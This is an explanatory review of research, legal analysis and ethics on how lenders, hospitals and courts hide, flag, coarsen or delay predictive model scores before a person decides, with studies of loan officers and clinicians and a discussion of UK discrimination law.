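# Changing what decision-makers see of a model's predictions: methods, evidence, law and ethics

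## What lies between a model's prediction and a human decision

Banks, hospitals and courts widely use predictive models to estimate how likely it is that a borrower will repay a loan, a patient has an infection or a defendant will miss a court date. In serious matters, a person usually still makes the decision and treats the estimate as one piece of evidence. Someone therefore has to decide whether, when and in what form that person sees the estimate. A post-hoc intervention changes one or more of these choices without changing the trained model. Even a small change, such as replacing a percentage with a yes or no, can affect who gets a loan.

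### One applicant, five screens

Consumer lending is a convenient example because researchers can check each decision against whether the borrower repaid. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 loan specialists in the United States and gave each 50 real past applications to approve or deny. Each application listed the loan amount, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three outside credit scores. The specialists earned ten cents for every correct decision. The researchers had also trained a model on the records of 300,000 applicants and used it to estimate the probability of repayment for each application.

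Each specialist worked on ten applications in each of five formats. Suppose the model gives one applicant a 55% chance of repaying. The table shows what an officer would read about that applicant in each format, and how often the specialists decided correctly using that format.

| What the officer reads about the 55% applicant | Correct decisions in this format |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 68% |
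| The figure itself, 55 | 70% |
| The score is above 30 | 69% |
| The score is above 50 | 74% |
| The score is below 70 | 67% |

Every row uses the same model. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82% of the time. Only the cut-off at 50 clearly improved on the officers' unaided decisions. The gain from showing the raw probability, which contains the most information, was too small to distinguish from chance.

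Showing the officers less information worked better because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file, which in this experiment added nothing to what the model already had. An officer with a mildly bad impression of an applicant might treat 55% as a coin toss and refuse. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the same applicant is grouped with people at 70% or 90%, and the officer becomes readier to approve. But the officer can no longer tell 55% from 95%, which would lead to worse decisions if the officer knew things the model did not. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) finds a general theoretical limit of this kind. A designer has the most trouble correcting a biased user in the decisions where information is worth most to a rational user.

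### The parties, and what "post-hoc" means

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from model to result into a prediction, an assessment, a decision and an outcome. In lending, the model uses a credit history to estimate the probability of default. A rule then sorts the applicant into a category such as high or low risk, and the officer approves or refuses the loan. The outcome is whether the borrower has defaulted two years later. The prediction affects the outcome only through the decision, so telling a decision-maker that a risk is 80% can help only if they then act differently.

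Four parties are involved in this process. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, here the lender, uses it. The loan officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Either the developer or the deployer may write the rule for what appears on the officer's screen. In US mortgage lending, for example, the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run underwriting systems that report categories such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer", so a lender works with categories whose boundaries another organisation set.

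"Post-hoc" here means after training. A post-hoc intervention changes what a loan officer learns about the model's estimate and the lender's decision threshold, the cut-off at which the lender converts a probability into a label or an automatic refusal. It leaves the estimate and the threshold themselves unchanged. A lender unhappy with its officers' decisions could instead change either one. Retraining the model on new data could move the 55% applicant's estimate to 48% or 63%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would leave the estimate at 55% but relabel the applicant as high risk.

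In practice the distinction is less clear, because a new threshold also changes how people behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who has limited capacity to act on "high risk" labels and heeds them less as their number grows. It also models a judge who sees scores in only some cases and ignores them for the sake of consistency. If real decision-makers behave this way, a rule that hides some predictions will weaken the influence of those it shows.

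### The main kinds of intervention

Withholding means hiding the prediction in some cases. A bank might hide the score whenever the model's probability is close to 50%, leaving the officer to decide from the file alone. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective abstention when the model's own uncertainty triggers it. Flagging, which the paper calls selective friction, keeps the doubtful prediction on the screen with a yellow flag beside it, prompting the officer to slow down and look again. Alarm-only display is familiar from hospitals, where a sepsis model may page a nurse when it labels a patient high-risk and otherwise send nothing. Withholding and alarm-only display are both forms of gating, which means showing a prediction only when a set condition holds.

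Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I stay or should I show?* that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the prediction would help. They propose deciding whether to show a prediction by taking the error rate people would have without it and subtracting the rate they would have with it. If officers err on 30% of a certain type of application alone and on 20% with the model's help, the value of showing the prediction is ten percentage points. If help raises their errors to 35%, the value is minus five and the bank should withhold the prediction. Both effects have been measured. People sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones were right about 79% of the time unaided and 76% when they always saw the model's answer, while on noisy photographs the model's suggestions raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. On the emails, accuracy reached about 81% with a rule that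 estimated the value of showing each prediction and showed predictions for at most 30% of the emails.

An explanation gives a loan officer reasons along with the score, for instance that a short employment record counted against the applicant. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan officers, reported in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that officers who could see the algorithm's main factors were better at choosing when to disagree with it, because they could spot cases in which the factors contradicted one another. They did not disagree with it much more often.

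A bank can also ask for a judgement first and reveal the score afterwards. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial with a bank's small-business credit committees. In one arm, according to a summary by the research group Innovation Growth Lab, the committee knew that it would receive the score only after evaluating the application. Output rose almost as much as in committees that already had the score, so much of the increase seems to have come from expecting a check. Dreyfuss and Hoong also varied the order and found no systematic difference, but they used an online survey, where no committee or manager was waiting for the result.

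Restating the confidence means expressing the same estimate differently, such as showing "above 50" instead of 55, or displaying a different number. Making rejection harder leaves the prediction unchanged but adds work for anyone who departs from it. For example, an officer might accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a justification for refusing it. Raji and colleagues mention a US state law, HB463, that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or file a reason for not doing so. Milder versions, called nudges, are interface features that make one choice easier without forbidding the others.

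### Calibration and the two errors

Several of these interventions rely on the model being calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70 of them repay. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. In the loan experiment, 66% of applicants repaid, so a model that gave every applicant a 66% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help an officer distinguish between them.

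A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong about particular groups, a problem central to Sargeant and colleagues' analysis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 applicants a 70% chance of repaying. Sixty of the 80 applicants with long credit histories repay, as do 10 of the 20 with short histories. The prediction is right for the 100 applicants as a whole, but somewhat too low for those with long histories, 75% of whom repay, and far too high for those with short histories, 50% of whom repay.

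A model can make two kinds of error. Suppose that 66 of another 100 applicants would repay and 34 would default, and that the model labels 30 of them high risk. If 22 of those 30 would default, the other 8, who would repay, are false positives. The remaining 12 defaulters, who are among the 70 labeled low risk, are false negatives. The meaning of "positive" depends on what the model is meant to detect. In a hospital that is usually a disease, so a false negative is a sick patient the model fails to flag. Raji and colleagues cite an outside test in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and also flagged too many without it.

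Lenders learn when a borrower they approved defaults, but not when an applicant they refused would have repaid. Even the data behind the loan experiment contain outcomes only for applicants the original lender had approved.

### Following too readily, or not enough

The model's errors become the officer's errors only if the officer accepts them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice, under-reliance or algorithm aversion. Both matter only where the person and the model disagree, so Raji and Liu describe automation bias as the probability that a decision-maker who would have decided otherwise follows the recommendation.

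Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 20 applications, and the model is right about 14 of them. An officer who always defers to the model gets 14 right, one who never does gets 6, and one who defers at random half the time can expect to get 10. Raising or lowering the officer's general trust in the model moves the result between 6 and 14. To do better than 14, the officer has to tell good advice from bad, which flags and explanations are meant to help with. Lu's loan officers did this in a fairly small set of cases, which accounted for the improvement. Lu told Arizona State University that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

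Several recent experiments found that people rely too little on AI predictions, although automation bias gets more public attention. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true. Participants moved too little towards the AI's assessment, mostly because they were overconfident in their own. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so the same person can rely on a model to save effort and still give its assessment too little weight. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the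 time. They followed a fair AI no more readily than a discriminatory one, and despite their low average reliance, the discriminatory AI still biased their choices against women.

How people receive advice also affects whether they take it. In Giacchetta and colleagues' email task, participants agreed with the model 96% of the time when they had asked for its prediction and 85% when the system showed it without a request.

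Which of the two errors does more damage depends largely on whether the human has something to add to the model's prediction. In the experiment with five screens, the specialists had nothing to add, so any departure from the model was likely to make the decision worse. In contrast, *Second Opinions*, a study of the online lender LendingClub, found that when staff reviewed a random subset of borrowers, their changes to interest rates helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's prediction. A display rule that pushes decision-makers towards the model would help the specialists but could discard what LendingClub's reviewers knew.

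### Who answers for the screen

The loan officer signs the decision, but whoever designs the screen also influences it. In the loan experiment, specialists who saw a cut-off of 70 instead of 50 made about seven fewer correct decisions in every hundred, although they were free to ignore the message. If a bank made that change, each extra mistake would be recorded under an officer's name, and no single file would show who chose the cut-off. The mortgage market already separates influence from liability. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that a lender that sells a non-compliant loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac remains liable even if the underwriting system recommended approval.

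Hiding a prediction does not recreate the conditions that existed before the model was introduced. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld some predictions, concludes that withholding them is "not necessarily neutral". The designer may also have its own interests. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares the losses from errors with a human who can pay for a closer review. The provider does best by designing its advice around the points at which the human would start or stop reviewing, even if that groups together cases that call for opposite actions. The provider's categories therefore help determine which applicants get a closer review.

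Decision-makers may prefer not to know why a model made its prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers overrode the AI more often once explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

Lu said in the interview with Arizona State University that accountability belongs to the whole decision-making system. He wants banks to define who has authority, set rules for overriding the algorithm and regularly review how overrides affect both kinds of error. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it leaves a refused applicant with no particular person to hold to account. Unless the bank records what the officer saw, no one can establish afterwards whether the refusal resulted from the model's prediction, the officer's judgment or the way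 the screen displayed the prediction.

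## Withholding doubtful predictions from hospital clinicians

A hospital that hides some of a model's predictions expects its clinicians to decide better without them. Whether they do depends on how people behave when they know a prediction is being hidden from them. Most researchers have assumed that people then decide as they would without a model. A few experiments have tested this, with mixed results.

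### The rule for staying silent

The logic of withholding doubtful predictions comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an input, and related the share of inputs it rejects to the share it gets wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates the rule using a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and a fixed amount *c*, less than one half, for declining. If the most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it carries an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should decline whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*.

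Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the question is whether a patient has pneumonia. The system answers "yes" when the probability of pneumonia is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and gives no answer in between. A rise from 88% to 96% does not change the answer, because both figures are above 80%.

When a model withholds a prediction in a hospital, someone still has to decide whether to give antibiotics, for example. The harm from withholding therefore varies from case to case and consists largely of the errors the clinician then makes. Methods known as learning to defer replace the fixed penalty *c* with an estimate of those errors. If the model is 75% likely to be right about a particular X-ray and the radiologist is 85% likely, the radiologist should read it.

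In decision support, the clinician decides every case and the model's prediction only informs the decision. The designer can therefore adapt Giacchetta and colleagues' comparison by replacing error rates with expected losses, and withhold a prediction when seeing it would increase the clinician's expected loss.

The result also depends on how the rule weights errors. The simple version gives every wrong answer the same weight. If a missed pneumonia harms patients more than a needless course of antibiotics, the hospital needs a separate weight for each error, and someone has to choose those weights.

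### What the simulations assume

To make this comparison, a designer has to know how well clinicians decide when the prediction is hidden. Researchers usually estimate this with a simulation on stored data. They collect doctors' unaided decisions and the model's predictions for the same cases, then apply the withholding rule. For each withheld case, they count the doctor's unaided decision as the result. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* points out that this assumes a person who reads "the model defers to you" decides as if no AI were involved.

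In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested a system that can read a chest X-ray alone, pass it to a radiologist, or pass it on with the AI's suggestion. On 324 X-rays, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, radiologists with the AI 92.3%, and the combined system 97.5%. But no radiologist worked with the combined system. The program chose afterwards among the AI's answers, readings made with the AI and readings made without it, and it pooled the radiologists into a single composite reader. This was still more realistic than the standard practice, which, according to Sun and colleagues, is to simulate the human readings as well.

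Withholding also changes which cases people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the mix was even. The images came from the same pool in both conditions, so the mix itself affected accuracy. A simulation that reuses readings from an ordinary mix of cases would not capture this effect.

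### The test with 259 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and New York University, tested the assumption in a setting close to hospital practice. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine, to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with intravenous diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so clinicians must make three separate decisions for each patient.

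The team wrote 45 cases from real patients' records, in a format similar to that of its 2023 study of AI explanations. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to settle the true diagnoses. A model then scored each case from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions, making 135 predictions. A score of 50 or more meant that the condition was likely.

Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see some scores replaced with "the model defers to you". Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

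No hospital could use the researchers' withholding rule, because it depended on knowing the true diagnoses. The researchers hid every prediction they had identified as wrong, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect rule. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 11% of those hidden were correct. A hospital would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty, so clinicians would still see the mistakes the model made with high confidence. The artificial rule let the researchers study how clinicians react to a missing prediction separately from how well a rule chooses which predictions to hide. It also tested withholding under close to the best possible conditions.

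The table covers only the decisions those 28 predictions concerned. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| Decisions on the 28 predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)* | 55% (40–69) |
| Treatment given without need (false positives) | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)* | 41% (19–68) |
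| Needed treatment missed (false negatives) | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)* | 42% (31–53)* |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)* | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnoses missed (false negatives) | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm when clinicians saw them. Hiding them brought needless treatment back to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when they were shown. Treatment accuracy was 55% with the wrong predictions hidden and 62% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers compared each AI condition only with the cases without AI, so they did not establish that 55% was a real improvement on the 50% accuracy when clinicians saw the wrong predictions.

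The intervals are wide because the study used only 28 predictions about 23 patients. Some differences are significant even though the intervals overlap, because the tests account for variation between patients, conditions and clinicians. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference between those cases and the others.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, and the accuracy results were consistent with the simulation's assumption. Clinicians were right 62% of the time when the model deferred and 63% with no AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. The paper emphasizes treatment because that is what affects patients. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence against the assumption comes from a secondary outcome.

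### The missing seven points

Under the assumption, hiding the wrong predictions should return treatment accuracy to 62%, but clinicians reached 55%. Showing the wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and hiding them recovered 5. Among patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 42 in every 100, compared with the 31 expected under the assumption. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure, so missed treatments are probably the worse errors to add.

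Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were mostly correct. On these, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with withholding. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with withholding. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that withholding works, and could miss the undertreatment.

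The gap also affects where the cut-off should lie. In this study, a mostly correct set of predictions raised treatment accuracy by 5 points and a mostly wrong set lowered it by 12. If *q* is the chance that a given prediction is correct, showing it changes expected accuracy by about 5*q* − 12(1 − *q*) points. If hiding a prediction does not affect accuracy, as assumed in the simulations, the hospital should hide it when this sum is negative, or when *q* is below about 71%. If hiding it lowers accuracy by 7 points, the sum must be below −7, and the cut-off falls to about 29%. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would then never hide anything, because a calibrated model that gives the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

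This rough calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad and applies effects measured on one set of predictions to another. The true harm from withholding predictions could also be zero. Still, the calculation suggests that a rule tuned on simulated data could withhold far too many predictions.

### Why silence helps in some experiments

In an earlier experiment, telling people that a model had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the AI, and 61.9% when they were told that it had deferred but not what it had predicted.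 The researchers think that people took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, because people and the model tended to do badly on the same photographs. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by only 5.1 points when the model was right, since most already agreed with it. When the model was wrong, people were close to guessing, and seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

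The clinicians also rated deferred cases harder than cases without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale), yet they missed more treatments. Screen layout may explain the difference between the two studies. A deferred photograph left one question and no answer from the AI, while the hospital survey showed the deferral message beside scores for the patient's other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may settle on heart failure because it comes to mind more easily. They also suggest that some clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the statement they had confirmed. The study did not test either idea. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data or other levels of expertise.

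The effect of withholding a prediction also depends on whether the person has already made a judgment. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. In the main condition, each participant entered an estimate first. A second model then predicted whether the risk algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than the participant's, and the participant saw the algorithm's estimate only if so. Otherwise the participant's first estimate stood, so the absence of advice could not influence that decision.

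Participants in this condition received advice on 37% of cases and made more accurate predictions than people who received it every time. The mix of errors changed here too. Participants gave a high-risk rating to 23% of defendants who would have kept to their terms, down from 38% with constant advice, and a low-risk rating to 51% of those who would have broken them, up from 42%. When the researchers instead used a rule that relied on the actual outcomes to give advice at the right moments every time, the two figures were 20% and 38%. The extra false negatives therefore seem to come from the learned rule's choice of cases. In the hospital study, where the rule was nearly perfect, they seem to come from the clinicians' response to the message.

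Participants also followed advice more often when they received it less often. In Noti and Chen's study, participants who saw an algorithm's estimate that differed from their own first estimate adopted it exactly in 74% of cases under selective advice, compared with 31% under constant advice. Better timing cannot fully explain this, because the figure was still 68% when advice was shown at random.

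Two newer experiments found no sign that people trust an adviser more when it sometimes declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated answers from a language model. They did not judge the answers to be more accurate when the model sometimes refused than when it never did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that withholding some advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept the advice they received, but did not raise their confidence in it.

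In that experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% of those who had earlier had advice withheld accepted it, compared with 38.2% of those who had always received it. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the more and less confident people, but the decrease among the less confident was not significant by itself in the main analysis.

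Constant advice seems to have tired the confident participants. They accepted fewer corrections as the session went on, although the advice was always sound, and those who had a break from it reported less mental effort. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

These results concern later advice, so they don't show what happens to the patient whose prediction is withheld. They do suggest that the same rule can affect staff differently, and the hospital data give some support for this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the group that had used such tools was also older and included more physicians. Despite their longer training, physicians recovered only 2 of the 10 points of treatment accuracy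 they had lost to wrong predictions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 13 of 18.

### Who answers for a missed treatment

A clinician who reads "the model defers to you" next to pneumonia might not prescribe antibiotics to a patient who turns out to have it. As with the loan officer, the mistake goes on record under the clinician's name and not the designer's, and the record may not show that the model had produced a score. The hidden score may even have been right, as about one in nine hidden scores were in the 259-clinician study. Clinicians can write down why they disagree with a prediction only if they can see it.

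Withholding also takes away the clinician's task of monitoring the algorithm for errors. Noti and Chen argue that people are poor at spotting when an algorithm is wrong, and that designers should consider giving this task to the AI system. A hospital that does so uses a filter to judge which predictions deserve a clinician's attention, and responsibility for that judgement should move to the hospital and the developer. The clinician would still answer for the examination, the X-ray and the laboratory results, which all remained in view. But the hospital should answer for errors made more likely by its choice to withhold predictions. It now has good reason to expect that clinicians, particularly those new to such tools, will miss some treatments.

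Some of the necessary record-keeping may become routine. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence scores of medical AI models, reports that regulators and professional bodies expect a description of deferral behaviour for each case. For the missed pneumonia, a useful description would include the hidden score, why the rule withheld it, the cut-off and the exact message on the screen. Hospitals would also need to count missed treatments separately for cases where the model deferred. Jabbour and colleagues advise against treating deferral as a safety measure by default, and want each hospital use evaluated by which errors are most acceptable there. The clinician cannot make that choice, because the cut-off is set before the message appears.

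## Withholding or flagging uncertain predictions under UK law: credit and reoffending

A British bank or police force that hides some of a model's predictions must decide whether its staff make better decisions without them, and must also comply with equality and data protection law. Sargeant and colleagues present what they believe is the first analysis of this legal problem in the UK. They compare selective abstention, which hides an uncertain prediction, with selective friction, which shows it beside a yellow flag, and conclude that the flag is legally preferable.

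In the first of two hypothetical cases, a loan officer approves or refuses a borrower. In the second, a judge chooses a strict or a light sentence after seeing a prediction of whether the offender will reoffend. Unlike a patient's pneumonia, the default or new offence is still in the future when the officer or judge decides, and it may never happen. A flag can therefore show the officer only how sure the model is.

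### What counts as uncertain

Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *p* is the model's probability that a borrower will repay, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. The deployer picks a threshold, and the software hides or flags every prediction whose entropy is at or above it. A threshold of 0.9 bits covers probabilities from about 0.32 to 0.68. For example, a predicted 60% chance that an applicant will repay has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the software would hide or flag it. A predicted 80% chance has an entropy of 0.72 bits and would be shown without a flag.

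The band above an entropy threshold of 0.9 out of 1 covers more than a third of the probability scale, because the entropy curve is nearly flat around its peak. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is equivalent to Chow's with a penalty *c* of about 0.32 for declining to answer.

The formula doesn't use ethnicity or sex, but its effects can differ between groups. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from ethnic minorities, whose credit histories are shorter on average. If 15% of the majority and 40% of the minority applicants fall inside the band, a lender that hides uncertain predictions leaves an officer to judge 120 majority and 80 minority applicants without a prediction. Minority applicants make up a fifth of all applicants but two-fifths of this group. These figures are invented, but Sargeant and colleagues cite research that links thin or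 noisy credit records to greater uncertainty about under-represented borrowers.

Some of that uncertainty may come from the model's error if it is calibrated overall but not within each group. For example, a model might give a 65% chance of repayment to borrowers who in fact repay 85% of the time, because it has seen few people like them. The correct probability would give an entropy of 0.61, well below the threshold, but the model's error raises it to 0.93. The software then hides or flags these borrowers' predictions, although the lender could have corrected the error by recalibrating the model.

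### Mistakes made with confidence

An entropy rule can also fail a group by withholding or flagging too few of its predictions. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five collections of images and text and withheld each model's least confident predictions. They divided each collection into groups by whether a misleading cue was present. In one collection, of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed.

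Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models declined more cases, but accuracy in the worst-served group often rose only a little or fell. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the model first answered every case and then only half of them. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. When a model that sorted photographs by hair colour declined more cases, its accuracy in the worst-served group fell, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

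In the lending example, minority applicants fall inside the band too often. The models that Jones and colleagues studied had a different problem. They were confidently wrong about some groups, so flagging or withholding uncertain predictions would not have caught those errors. The same minority could face both problems, with some applicants placed in the band needlessly and others refused because of a confident mistake.

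None of the five datasets concerned lending or crime. The researchers chose data in which models were known to pick up misleading cues, so the size of the effect in credit scoring is unknown. They also measured the accuracy of the models' answers, not the accuracy of people who had read those answers. When they trained models to perform about equally well for every group, withholding more predictions improved accuracy for all groups. That training requires a group label for each person in the data, which a lender may not have.

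### When the officer disagrees with a flagged prediction

A flagged loan application can end in four ways.

| Model's uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | Refuses | The officer checked the file and agreed, or followed the model despite the flag |
| Will repay | Refuses | The officer knew something the model did not, distrusted a flagged prediction, or was prejudiced |
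| Will repay | Approves | The officer confirmed the prediction, or accepted it without much thought |
| Will default | Approves | The officer supplied facts missing from the data, or favoured the applicant |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most that an officer will refuse someone the model expected to repay. For example, an applicant might have a 60% chance of repaying at a bank that lends above 50%. An officer who sees this favourable prediction without a flag will probably approve the loan. If the prediction is flagged as uncertain, the officer may read a warning about the model as a warning about the applicant. The applicant could then lose the loan because the lender holds little data on people like them, if that is why the model is uncertain.

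This can affect one group more than another even if officers are not prejudiced. In the invented example, suppose that half the flagged predictions in each group are favourable, and that officers refuse one in five of these applicants whatever their ethnicity. They refuse 12 of 60 in the majority and 8 of 40 in the minority, which is 1.5% of all majority applicants but 4% of all minority applicants. These percentages differ only because the software flags minority applicants more often.

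Overrides in the other direction could cancel this out. If officers also approved one in five of the flagged applicants whom the model expected to default, each group would gain as many loans as it lost. Sargeant and colleagues do not expect overrides to help under-represented borrowers in this way. But they rely on a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which they say covers lenders but is actually about bail judges. LendingClub's reviewers did add useful information about borrowers, so whether overrides would help in lending is still an open question. A flag might also make officers more cautious in general, leading them to refuse more loans.

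The same four outcomes apply to the judge, but a bad override does more harm. If the judge wrongly overrides an uncertain prediction that an offender will not reoffend, the offender may receive a strict sentence and closer supervision after release.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in services to the public, including lending, and in public functions such as policing. Protected characteristics include race, sex, disability, age and religion.

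Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. Apart from narrow exceptions in the statute, a lender cannot defend it by citing good motives or results. UK courts have generally required an "exact correspondence" between the stand-in and the characteristic, as between pregnancy and being female. Sargeant and colleagues think that neither hiding nor flagging uncertain predictions is direct discrimination, because entropy depends on data quality, conflicts between pieces of information and how well the model fits. The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues instead ask whether the algorithm treats the characteristic as a "but for" cause of the outcome. Sargeant and colleagues accept that account in principle but doubt that it extends to entropy.

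Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim, and concerns a neutral rule that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The claimant first identifies the rule, and a threshold of 0.9 bits applied to every applicant would qualify.

Next, the claimant has to show the disadvantage. If the lender hides uncertain predictions, a minority applicant could point to the 40% and 15% in the example. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference is enough, because applicants whose predictions are hidden wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Flags are harder to challenge. Everyone goes through the same process, so the claimant has to show that flagged applicants end up worse off, for instance because officers misread the warning.

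If the claimant succeeds at this stage, the lender can still defend the rule as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The aim might be to reduce wrongful refusals caused by uncertain predictions. The lender would have to show that hiding predictions reduces these refusals, and that it could not reasonably have used a less discriminatory method. Sargeant and colleagues name three such methods: recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, and flagging uncertain predictions.

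The case for recalibration is the strongest. It would move the borrowers with a true repayment rate of 85% out of the band, and a lender that knew of the error would struggle to explain why it had not corrected it. With separate thresholds, a lender that applied a stricter one to some applicants because of their race might face a claim of direct discrimination, which it could not justify. A flag is a less discriminatory method only if it does less harm to the group in question. Sargeant and colleagues infer from the flag's design that it does, since the officer keeps the prediction and all applicants stay in one process. But even-handed officers in the invented example refused a larger share of minority applicants, so the inference can fail.

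### A public body's duty to look for bias

A private lender may never examine these effects unless someone complains. Public bodies have less freedom to ignore the effects, because the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to an algorithm in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in 2020. The force had used automated facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that this failure breached the duty, and the claimant did not have to prove bias. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should question its supplier about calibration within groups before buying a tool, and keep checking once the tool is in use.

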